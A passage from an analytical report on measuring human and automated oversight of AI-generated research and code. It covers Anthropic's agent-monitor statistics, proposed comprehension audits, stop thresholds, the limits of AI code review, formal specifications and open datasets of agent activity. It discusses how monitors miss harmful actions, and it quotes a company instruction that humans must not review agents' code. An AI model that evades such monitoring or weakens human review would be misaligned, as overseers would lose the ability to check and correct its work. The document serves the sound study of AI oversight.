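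Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand. At that rate, 100,000 flagged transcripts a week imply a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People saw about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and between one in one million and one in two million of the total.

| Rate | What the published figures give |
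|---|---|
| Share of decisions blocked | About 0.002%, or at least 21,000 in August |
| Share of flagged transcripts passed to people | About 0.05% |
| Share of all transcripts passed to people | About 0.00005% to 0.0001% |
| Share of blocks that were justified | Unknown without people's verdicts on a sample of blocks |
| Share of harmful actions that the monitor let through | Unknown without planted cases or a random sample of permitted actions |
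| Audit yield of the human reviews | Unknown without the number of the 50 that were real problems |

We can't work out even the number of harmful actions from the blocks. If the monitor wrongly stopped one in every 47,000 harmless decisions, false alarms could account for every block. Or every block could have been correct, and the monitor could have missed many more actions of the same kind.

A trend in the share blocked would be just as hard to interpret. The share might double because a new model behaves worse, because Anthropic made the monitor stricter, or because agents took on work with more opportunities for harm. Anthropic proposes that companies report how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag something, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Those measures would show how much monitoring companies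 do, but all of them could improve while the share of problems caught fell.

The two monitoring systems may not cover the same activity. A billion decisions a month is about 230 million a week, which would be only two to five decisions per transcript if they did. That seems very few for agents that can work for hours, so combining rates from the two systems is risky. The 50 weekly cases cover only part of the human checking at the company, because they leave out the attention engineers give to their own agents' work.

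Anthropic could fill most of the table's gaps with modest effort. Each month, people could judge a few hundred random blocks and a few hundred random transcripts that no system had flagged, and Anthropic could report the results alongside the monitor's detection rate on planted cases. The random transcripts would reveal little about rare disasters, for the reason given above, but they would show whether ordinary problems were becoming more common. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company will publish its measures regularly, so a consistent series could begin with the August figures.

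### Auditing people's understanding

Auditors can also check how well people understand a sample of the work they accepted. Bodkin and colleagues, whose analysis of open-source projects found falling comment rates, propose "comprehension audits" for companies that use AI to do AI research. The audits would sample contributions, which are pieces of work with a single purpose, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of commits across many pull requests, or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result would have to be able to explain it, however much of it an AI did.

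The auditors would ideally come from outside the company and work inside it for months, with access to its code and documents. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have fallen. They prepare without telling the contributors, then call a meeting with too little notice for anyone to learn the material from scratch. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles an oral exam. Contributors may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or answer questions.

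An auditor might ask the engineer what happens to the saved basket when two customers share a computer, and then ask to see the code that handles this case. At least one person on the team must be able to answer each question about the design, the behaviour of the code and the process that led to it. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. The team does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field has no such explanation.

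Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a tool that tries many training set-ups and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team lead explains the design well. When the auditor asks what the tool does with a training run that stops early, he says it excludes the run. A colleague then opens the code and sees that the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The contribution fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request and all the tests had passed.

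In the other case, an engineer sees a strange benchmark result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. He can't justify leaving out the first, and he never entered the anomaly in the bug tracker. He still passes the audit, with recommendations, because he knows what he did, which causes were possible and what remains unexplained. Because the audit separates poor judgement from poor understanding, a rise in failures would be evidence that people were losing track of the work, whatever the quality of the model.

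If a contribution fails its audit, the company must immediately pause the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases, until the auditors have verified that someone understands the contribution. A conditional pass, for gaps in less important parts, sets a deadline for a meeting. If the meeting doesn't take place by then, the contribution is on hold until it does. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its right to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases.

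### What a few dozen comprehension audits could detect

The formula for the number of repeated runs needed to expose an agent's rarer choices also gives the number of random audits needed to see at least one failure. If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of seeing one. A 90% chance takes 22 audits at a failure rate of 10%, and 45 at a rate of 5%. Like the earlier arithmetic, this assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, a true rate of 10% would look like 5%, and a 90% chance would take 45 audits instead of 22.

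These numbers are enough to cause concern but not to measure a trend. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to 29%. Bodkin and colleagues propose choosing some audits at random, and reporting them separately from the targeted ones, so that companies can follow trends. They estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. At that rate, the 200 audits a year needed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% would occupy about five full-time auditors. A large AI company could easily afford them if it could find people with the expertise.

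### Would comprehension audits work?

The obvious way to cheat in an audit is to study the work just beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unscripted follow-up questions to prevent this, and ask auditors to judge what people understood when they approved the work. That judgment seems difficult, because an engineer who first read the code the evening before the meeting may be hard to tell apart from one who read it before approving it, unless notes or review comments from the time of approval survive.

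The system also won't work if people fear for their jobs, because it depends on frank answers. The proposal bars disciplinary action and makes understanding a collective responsibility, so that no one person takes the blame. That may be hard to maintain when one person's wrong answer has held up a major release. Auditors also face pressure if the company pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer that the law require audits and that the company not choose the auditors.

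A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work if other AI systems can check it. Bodkin and colleagues answer that no one has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that those who would rely on it should have to show that it is. That is a reasonable default for systems that could do great harm, but it is less convincing for the shop's basket, where a misunderstanding would be easy to fix. Their proposal, however, covers only companies at the frontier of AI.

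No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone passed a pilot, it could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audits can't detect when they don't. To help tell which, a company could use the equivalent of planted problems. It could give a few teams of volunteers an evening to prepare for an audit on contributions they had not worked on, without telling the auditors which teams these were. If the volunteers passed, the audit would be too easy.

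The audits may also change what they measure. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and co-authors in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. They count this as a benefit, and it probably is, but it means the first year of audits would not show how well people understood their work before the audits began.

### Should a number trigger a stop?

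Bodkin and colleagues object that the defect records Chan and colleagues propose include no threshold that obliges a company to act. The same objection applies to the figures on monitoring and interventions that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. A company can report worsening numbers every quarter and carry on as before. Agreeing on a limit beforehand makes it harder to excuse bad numbers when a release is due. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their own indirect measures of attention, such as comments per line, also lack a clear threshold, so they use them only to choose what to audit.

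One argument against fixed limits is that a precise number may have little to do with the danger. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one researcher warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less connected it is to the abstract risk behind it. This problem would be especially serious for a limit on audit yield, because a company could stay below the limit by hiring worse auditors. Any such limit would need to be paired with a minimum detection rate for planted problems.

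Companies can also reach a limit without stopping if they haven't agreed on what they must do when they reach it. Mowshowitz reports that after METR investigated AI-assisted research at Anthropic, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy appeared to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also lists a criticism by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of that policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

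Companies may still be right to revise a limit that turns out to be badly chosen. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies will never make a strict rule if they can never relax it. But he thinks the bar for changing a rule should be much higher than it is now, especially when the change would allow a pending release.

Comprehension audits avoid some of these problems by tying the consequence to a single piece of work instead of a company-wide rate. The proposal still leaves each company to decide in its safety policy how many failures are too many. Auditors also have to judge which gaps are "significant" and which components are "important", so the pilot would test whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time.

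Limits on a sampled rate also have to allow for chance. Suppose the shop stops merging agents' code whenever more than 2% of 500 audited pull requests have a problem. If the true rate is 1.5%, it will stop needlessly about 14% of the time. If the true rate is 3%, it will keep merging about 12% of the time. Checking a bad result against 1,000 new pull requests before stopping would cut the chance of a needless stop to about 1% and still catch the 3% rate about 85% of the time. But the extra audits would take weeks, and the shop would have to decide beforehand whether to keep merging agents' code in the meantime.

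## Does automated checking narrow the gaps?

Most measurements so far count what people check. If machines can check the work just as well, a fall in human checking may be harmless, and a company that counts only human reviews will wrongly record a widening gap.

One argument for automated checking is that its cost could fall. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, checking stays expensive because computing power doesn't lower its cost. But tests, proof checkers and AI reviewers all run on computing power, so they could become cheaper and better along with the models that write the code. A test written once can also run on every later change. Automated checks may not need to be very good to beat human review, since participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed defects while feeling sure of the code.

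Some companies already act on this argument. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from the software security foundation OWASP and the free operating system project Debian require a human to review every change.

Machines would have to do a growing share of the checking. In the earlier example, people could check 32 hours of agents' work a day. If agents deliver 64 hours of work, automatic checks must settle half of it. At 128 hours they must settle three quarters, and at 256 hours seven eighths. Each time output doubles, the share left for people to check must halve.

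At the mid-sized company that He and colleagues studied, automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. Yet reverts, which undo an earlier change, and fixes after merging stayed flat. This is somewhat encouraging, because both should have risen if the automated reviewers had been missing many more serious errors. But this is one company, and neither measure includes errors that nobody has noticed yet.

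### AI code review

AI review is now common, though it covers less than its adoption rate suggests. In the data that Chen and Stratton used to study review delays, 80% of companies had some form of AI review by March 2026, and AI agents wrote 23.3% of review comments. Press reports differ on what agents did in another 10.8% of pull requests. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) says agents took part in them, while UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* says agents were "responsible for" them, which could mean that agents wrote them.

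If agents reviewed 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of all comments, they left about twice as many comments on each pull request they reviewed as the average pull request receives in total. Their share of comments would then overstate how much of the code they checked. If agents instead wrote the code in those 10.8% of pull requests, the figure doesn't measure how much they reviewed.

A separate Jellyfish analysis of 400 companies found AI reviewers on 22% of code reviews at the average company that used them, and on 92% at the heaviest user. Comparing the 22% with the 10.8% would be weak evidence of a trend even if both measured reviewing, because the 22% is an average over companies that use AI reviewers, while the 10.8% pools pull requests from all companies.

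Developers like AI review, but it doesn't seem to reduce their workload. In the *Level Up!* survey of 2,590 respondents at a large multinational company in July and August 2026, 82% had used AI for review. Most said it had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, against 4% who said it had made them worse) and made them faster (68%). Yet those who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who hadn't, probably because people with long queues are more likely to try AI. A backlog can grow even when reviewing gets faster. If each review takes 20% less time but twice as many pull requests arrive, the total work rises by 60%.

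The survey also suggests that AI reviewers often miss important issues. Of those who answered the question, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 35% said that the comments were inaccurate at least half the time. One interviewee described comments that sounded plausible but made no sense, and developers who introduced new problems by changing their code to comply.

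Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more direct measurement. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service.

Those bugs had all got past the engineers and the other checks of the time, which makes the result more useful than an ordinary detection rate. Suppose a batch of code has 50 errors. People find 25 of them, and an AI reviewer finds 30, a detection rate of 60%. If the AI's misses are unrelated to theirs, it finds 15 of the 25 errors they missed, and 10 escape both. But if it finds the same 25 and only 5 others, 20 escape both. To learn how much an AI reviewer adds, a company should measure its detection rate on the errors that people miss.

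An extra check that stops a third of the errors other checks miss is valuable, but a 50% increase in the amount of code cancels it out. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if the reviewer had stopped a third of the missed errors throughout, the number missed by other checks per line would have had to fall by about four fifths to keep the total constant. That number may have fallen a great deal, because many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. The company gives no count of recent incidents that would show whether it fell enough, and no false-alarm rate for the reviewer.

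Many organisations check the AI reviewer only for false alarms. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review. In the survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. This catches mistaken warnings but not errors the reviewer missed. The survey also found that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. An agent that misunderstood a request when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when reviewing.

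### Code that passes its tests and still isn't acceptable

Automated tests check only what someone thought to test. Suppose the agent that limited login attempts at the online shop also writes a test, which enters five wrong passwords and confirms that the account is locked. The test passes, but the engineer would still reject the change because it lets a stranger lock customers out. The test can't catch this problem, because it was written to confirm that wrong passwords lock the account.

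Developers interviewed for *Level Up!* described similar cases, in which a change can pass its tests and fix a local fault but cause harm elsewhere that only someone who knows the product well can see. In one case, an AI-written fix to a mail product solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in the way people normally view their mail. The team realised this only after the change was merged.

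Such problems are common, though they don't appear in most pull requests. In the survey, 27% of respondents said they met subtly incorrect code at least half the time; 40% thought this had increased since AI-assisted coding began, and 26% thought it had decreased. A third said that code failed to follow the project's architecture or style at least half the time, with no clear change since AI arrived, and 27% said that code duplicated something already in the project at least that often. Duplicated code usually passes tests because it works, but maintainers have good reason to reject it, since someone must then keep both versions consistent.

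Test pass rates will therefore tend to overstate how much of an agent's work people would accept. To measure the difference, the shop could have maintainers judge a random sample of changes that passed every test, without telling them which model wrote each one. If they reject 30% of the older model's changes and 15% of the newer one's, the tests have become a better guide to acceptable work, at least for those two models.

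Automatic feedback also changes which errors are left for people to find. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared chatbots with agents on code for statistical analysis in economics. The agents removed almost all "loud" failures, where the script doesn't run or doesn't return every result. They removed only about half of the "silent" ones, where the script runs but returns a wrong value.

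For example, if 100 chatbot scripts contain 20 loud failures and 10 silent ones, agents might leave one loud failure and five silent ones. Total failures fall from 30 to six, but the silent share rises from a third to five sixths. So people reviewing the agents' scripts will probably catch a smaller share of the errors, as with model B's subtle errors.

### Machine-checked proofs

Automated checking works best in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a reader can know that a proof is valid without following the argument. If a new model writes a proof ten times as long as the previous model's, the computer has more to check, but the human work may not grow at all.

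OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows how much difference automated checking makes. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check. If a specialist needed 20 hours to read each of the roughly 400 others, the reading would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person.

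Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A proof checker rejects any proof in which a wrong sign breaks a step, so it reliably catches such mistakes, which a tired reader may miss. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, which is an early minimum for the share with errors because, as with escape rates in software, readers need time to find the rest.

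Even when a proof is correct, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it was supposed to mean. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. The formal statement should say that for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the statement leaves out "larger than n", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove it. The checker will accept that proof, even though the original conjecture remains unproved.

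Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, though the reader must also check any new definitions it relies on. Well-known conjectures are easier still to check, because their wording has been stable for decades and many experts know what they mean. The saved basket has no such statement, so someone would have to write one, and then another for the next feature.

### From a request to a formal specification

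In software, an agent can write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and a verifier can check the proof. But as Lahiri argues, only the user can ultimately say whether the specification is right. If agents could turn plain-language requests into faithful specifications, people would have much less checking of specifications to do.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents write specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies programs written in Rust. It used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. One part of each specification defines which inputs are valid, and the other defines which outputs are correct for each valid input. The agents could run the verifier on sample cases and revise their drafts.

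One of their illustrations asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number isn't there. A specification can fail in four ways:

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects valid inputs | Requires every number to be larger than the one before, so it excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The program has no guarantee on lists with repeats |
| Accepts invalid inputs | Doesn't require the list to be sorted | A correct program may fail verification |
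| Rejects correct outputs | Doesn't allow −1 | A correct program fails verification |
| Accepts wrong outputs | Allows any position that holds the number | A program that returns the third 20 passes |

The last fault is the most worrying for users because the verifier certifies a program that gives wrong answers. The first is similar because the proof covers fewer cases than the user thinks.

Agarwal and colleagues graded the specifications by converting them into programs and running them on test cases of all four kinds. A specification had to pass every case. Some cases came from Codeforces' official tests and others from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed, and measured success fell steadily as the tests became more numerous and varied. A sparse test suite would therefore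 have overstated the models' success.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the 581 tasks. The other leading models solved between 51.1% and 57.8%, and the open models between 21.5% and 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could write correct programs for. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, so current scores may well be higher. Rerunning the same tasks on each generation of models would show how scores change over time.

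Agarwal and colleagues also measured how often an AI checker missed failures, which companies rarely do. Their language-model judge missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught. If a company used such a judge on specifications of which 22% were faulty, about Gemini's failure rate, nearly 6% of all the specifications would be faulty and still pass. With specifications from a model that fails half the time, the figure would be 13%. The judge's true miss rate could be higher, because the tests may also miss some faults.

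People miss faults in specifications too. Lahiri describes an automatic method that alters known correct answers and counts how many of the altered answers a specification rejects. A specification that accepts many of them is too weak. In one evaluation, automatic measures of this kind found three specifications that human experts had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones that the experts had missed. But the method needs correct answers to start from, and for a new feature the user must supply them.

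Contest problems are also much more precise than most requests at work. They list the valid inputs and define the right output, so *Verus-SpecGym* mainly tests translation and has little to do with the intent gap in the narrow sense. If the shop's engineer asks only to "limit repeated login attempts", an agent could specify a limit per account, prove that its code enforces it, and still deliver something the engineer doesn't want.

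A formal specification could still make the intent gap easier to see. It has to state whether the limit applies to an account or a network address, so the engineer could find that choice in one line instead of searching the code. Most users would need someone to translate that line into plain language, and someone would have to check the translation too.

Reviewers already seem to be moving towards such questions. In the *Level Up!* survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. In the same survey, 56% said they now spent more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem. AI makes this shift possible by removing minor faults, but interviewees also said the amount of code forced it on them. Some of that effort goes into working out why a change exists. One developer said he often asks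 authors whether they meant to include something, and they often say no.

### When finding outruns fixing

Automated checking reduces errors only if someone acts on what it finds, and it can find flaws faster than people fix them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, so many that patching flaws, rather than finding them, became the bottleneck.

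Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws gives an idea of the backlog of unfixed ones. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck, a security firm critical of the project, had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher because maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. They have also had little time to fix recently reported flaws. Even so, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become.

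The backlog grows whenever new findings arrive faster than people can deal with them. If an AI reviewer raises 200 valid problems a week and a team can fix 50, the backlog reaches 1,950 after 13 weeks. With a better reviewer that raises 400 a week, it would reach 4,550 if the team still fixes 50. The better reviewer is still useful if it helps the team choose the most serious problems first, but harmful if the number of warnings leads people to ignore them.

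Ordinary code review shows signs of this. In the *Level Up!* survey, 45% of respondents said authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. Some of the comments probably didn't need an answer, since 42% reported nitpicking at least half the time. But 23% said comments went unanswered at least half the time when a response was necessary. One interviewee thought people ignored the review bot because its first versions had been noisy.

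An attacker can exploit a flaw in the ledger's software even if a machine has already reported it. For security, a finding should therefore count as an escaped error until someone repairs it or shows that it is harmless. The shop could report the number of open findings, their severity and their median age. If the AI reviewer's detection rate rises while the median age of serious findings goes from one week to ten, the ledger may be no better protected despite the improved checking.

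### How to count automated checks

Counting human and machine checks together can hide a large change in who does the checking. Suppose the shop sorts its pull requests as follows:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by a person and a machine | 300 | 400 |
| Checked by a person only | 500 | 100 |
| Checked by a machine only | 100 | 1,200 |
| Not checked | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 |

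The share that a person checked has dropped from 80% to 25%, but the share checked by either a person or an automated tool has dropped only from 90% to 85%. Oversight therefore appears to have collapsed by the first measure but changed little by the second. The open-source records have the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues found less human review as signs of automation increased, but human review would have fallen in the same way whether AI reviewers were replacing it well or badly.

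The 1,200 pull requests that only a machine checked determine which figure is closer to the truth. If 5% of them, or 60, are flawed, a machine that finds 90% of flaws misses six, and one that finds 30% misses 42. The shop should therefore report the two kinds of checking separately and give the machine's miss rate alongside its coverage.

The methods for measuring how many errors human reviewers miss also work for AI reviewers. The shop can plant errors in code before the AI reviews it, and have experts closely review a random sample of the code it approved. Running an AI reviewer on 1,000 examples costs little, so the shop can plant many more errors than in a test of people, but they must still resemble real errors.

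Reviewers and authors are both models, and both change. If the shop upgrades them together and the detection rate stays at 60%, the new reviewer may be better and the new author's errors harder to find. To separate the two, the shop can run both reviewers on both sets of code:

| Share of known errors found | Old model's code | New model's code |
|---|---|---|
| Old AI reviewer | 60% | 45% |
| New AI reviewer | 75% | 60% |

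In this example, the new reviewer finds 15 percentage points more of the errors in either model's code, just enough to offset the harder errors in the new code. The shop can also use the old outputs it keeps for testing its human reviewers to compare the two automated reviewers, but it must do so before the provider retires the old one.

The shop should also record which model did the reviewing. If the same model wrote the code, the shop could have another company's model review a sample. Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee more coverage. Developers in the *Level Up!* study often ran several AI reviewers on one pull request, and some noted that the reviewers sometimes caught the same issues.

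Time people spend dealing with AI findings still counts as checking time. If an AI reviewer saves an engineer 20 minutes of reading but produces comments that take 15 minutes to verify, the net saving is five minutes. In the survey, 28% said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time.

Most organisations don't yet collect enough data to know whether AI review can safely replace some of their human review. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 30% of respondents said their organisations track AI token use, but only 22% said they track defects that reach production.

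## Which existing records could already support a trend line?

Public GitHub history is the best existing source for a trend in the verification gap, because it covers the years before coding agents and anyone can use it. The intent gap has no comparable record. The oldest large collection of developers' requests to coding assistants starts in September 2024, and it doesn't show which model answered them.

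A good source covers several model generations, starts before agents were in use, identifies the model, keeps its definitions stable and is open to outsiders. Two large collections come close to meeting some of these criteria. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects pull requests written by agents, and *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects step-by-step logs of agents at work. The tool SpecStory, also in the table, saves chats with coding assistants as files. Its users' public files make up most of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

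| Source | Period | Starts before agents? | Model label? | Stable definitions? | Open to outsiders? | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub history | Since 2008 | Yes | Sometimes, in commit messages | Mostly | Yes | Review coverage, comments per line, later fixes |
| AIDev | December 2024 to July 2025 | No | Agent only | Changed between releases | Yes | Review of agents' pull requests |
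| AgentLogs | May 2025 to September 2026 | No | For 75% of sessions | Mostly | Yes | Requests, follow-ups, open decisions |
| SWE-chat | January to September 2026 | No | Yes | Mostly, but the mix of users changes | Yes | Interruptions, pushback, questions |
| SpecStory chats | September 2024 to April 2026 | No | No | File format changed | Yes, by collecting them again | Visible misunderstandings |
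| Public ChatGPT conversations | 2023 and 2024 | Yes, but few delegated tasks | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Complaints and corrections |
| Jellyfish | To August 2026 | Yes | Date of adoption only | Changed between analyses | No | Review time, comments, finished tasks |
| AI providers' usage logs | Varies | No | Known to the company | Each company sets its own | Summaries only | Interventions |
| Company monitoring reports | From August 2026 at Anthropic | No | Known to the company | Too new to tell | Summaries only | Share of agents' activity that anyone checks |
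| METR's task results | Models since 2019 | Yes | Yes | Revised, with some old models rerun | Mostly | Capability, human-equivalent time |
| Vulnerability databases | Since 1999 | Yes | Rarely | Search effort changes | Yes | Escaped errors |

METR's results pass nearly every test, but they measure what models can do, so they can serve as the horizontal axis of a trend line but not as a measure of the gap. Vulnerability databases go back furthest, but the number of entries also rises when people search harder, as they did in Project Glasswing, so an increase can reflect better checking. Jellyfish has the early records and the detail that Chen and Stratton needed, but nobody can repeat their analysis without the company's cooperation.

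### Pull requests written by agents

AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, made by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The collection stops at 1 August 2025. For each pull request, AIDev lists the title, description, agent, dates, project, user and whether it was still open. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents' work by their bot accounts, by labels that the agents' platforms add, and by data in the commits.

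Only the curated part of the collection includes review data. It covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), and adds 28,875 review verdicts, 19,450 comments on specific lines, the changes to each file, and a timeline of events. Anyone can download both the full collection and the curated part. Li and colleagues list each project's licence but give none for the collection as a whole, so users should check the terms on the download page before republishing anything.

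AIDev covers too short a period to show a trend across model generations, and its averages depend heavily on Codex, which wrote 65% of the curated pull requests even though OpenAI only released it in May 2025. A monthly average over all five agents would therefore mostly reflect the arrival of Codex.

The definition of a popular project also changed between the two releases. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the first release, required at least 500 stars, which left 7,122 pull requests. Anyone comparing published results from the two could mistake the effect of the later, lower threshold for a change in how people review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) avoids this problem by naming the exact revision it used and giving a digital fingerprint of the data.

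A companion set of 6,618 pull requests from human accounts has limited use as a baseline. It covers January to June 2025, when agents were already in use, and it lacks commit details that *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) had to fetch from GitHub. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) also warns that people may have submitted agents' code under their own names, and shows that each agent leaves recognisable patterns in its pull requests.

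AIDev records the agent but not the model. Commit messages can sometimes supply the model, because Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author, often with the model version. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found 7.8 million such commits in 13 months of public GitHub history. However, AIDev's curated part contains only 459 pull requests written by Claude Code.

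These labels are also incomplete. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Codex's command-line tool leaves no trace by default, and that many projects squash a pull request's commits into one, which can erase the co-author line. Commit messages are therefore better for comparing successive Claude models than for comparing Claude with competing models.

### Transcripts of people working with agents

AgentLogs is the largest open collection of transcripts, with 635,886 sessions on 363,624 tasks in 40,565 projects. GitHub runs agents on its own servers and displays their sessions on the pages of public projects, so Richards and colleagues could collect them, including those that failed, without asking developers to install anything. Each log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning, every command and file edit, the token count, and a link to the resulting pull request. Its CC BY 4.0 licence allows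 reuse with credit.

AgentLogs records the model version for about three quarters of its sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used in 25.9% of all sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.3-Codex in 9.5%. Nearly all the sessions ran inside GitHub's own Copilot agent, so the scaffold differs less than it would across products. This makes AgentLogs good for comparing models, though it is a poor guide to other products.

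The session counts still need cleaning. In two weeks of November and December 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were code review requests, which are rare at other times. GitHub probably logged these requests as agent sessions briefly. Use of the platform also fell from about 3,000 sessions a day in April 2026 to 840 in September, and the people who stayed may differ from those who left.

SWE-chat is smaller but has more data on what the human users did. Its September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with prompts, replies, tool calls and a record of whether the person or the agent wrote each committed line. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counts 15 model versions in the April release and gives its licence as ODC-BY 1.0, which also allows reuse with credit.

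A log reaches SWE-chat only if the developer commits it, so sessions that developers give up on are likely to be missing. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the average success score, 73.2 out of 100 for the recorded sessions, would drop to 58.6 if missing sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero. A change in how often people abandon sessions could therefore create a false trend.

*Between the Commits* (2026) reports a median of only eight sessions per project in the earlier release. A few projects have far more. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) calculates that one of them would supply about 31% of a random sample from the part of the data it used. To limit this imbalance, the paper took one session from each project in turn, up to four per project. A trend line could use the same rule every month.

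The SpecStory files go back further and cover 14,789 sessions from 1,441 projects. Many early files don't record which agent was used, let alone which model. Tang and colleagues have released their labels and the program that collects the files, but not the raw chats, because many projects' licences don't clearly allow it. Anyone who wanted the text would have to collect it again, and would miss whatever developers have deleted since.

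AgentLogs has eased the shortage of open transcripts that Wang and colleagues described, though much larger records remain closed. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which Microsoft researchers analyzed 13.5 million Copilot conversations but published only totals.

### A worked trend line from public code reviews

The open-source data of Bodkin and colleagues can show how to build a series from their comment rate, which is the number of human comments per thousand changed lines.

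The selection should keep the projects and the counting rules constant. Of the 2,135 projects in the data, 332 had at least five pull requests in every quarter studied, and limiting the series to these prevents new projects from shifting the average. The series leaves out the 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk. It counts only comments made in a pull request's first eight weeks. This omits little, since Bodkin and colleagues found that over 97% of reviews, comments and merges came within that time in the two quarters they checked. They also count at most 20 comments per reviewer and 20,000 lines per pull request, so that one long argument or one huge generated file can't dominate a month's figures.

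| Month | Comments per thousand lines, no AI detected | Comments per thousand lines, AI detected |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 4.04 | None detected |
| October 2025 | 3.16 (2.97 to 3.38) | 2.56 (1.82 to 3.66) |
| January 2026 | 2.37 (2.21 to 2.53) | 1.71 (1.37 to 2.11) |
| April 2026 | 2.24 (2.10 to 2.39) | 2.04 (1.78 to 2.33) |
| June 2026 | 2.11 (1.97 to 2.24) | 1.45 (1.29 to 1.64) |

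The brackets give 95% intervals. Keeping the set of projects constant changes the result only modestly. By June 2026, the comment rate on pull requests without detected AI use was 52% of its early-2024 level in the constant set, compared with 46% across all projects.

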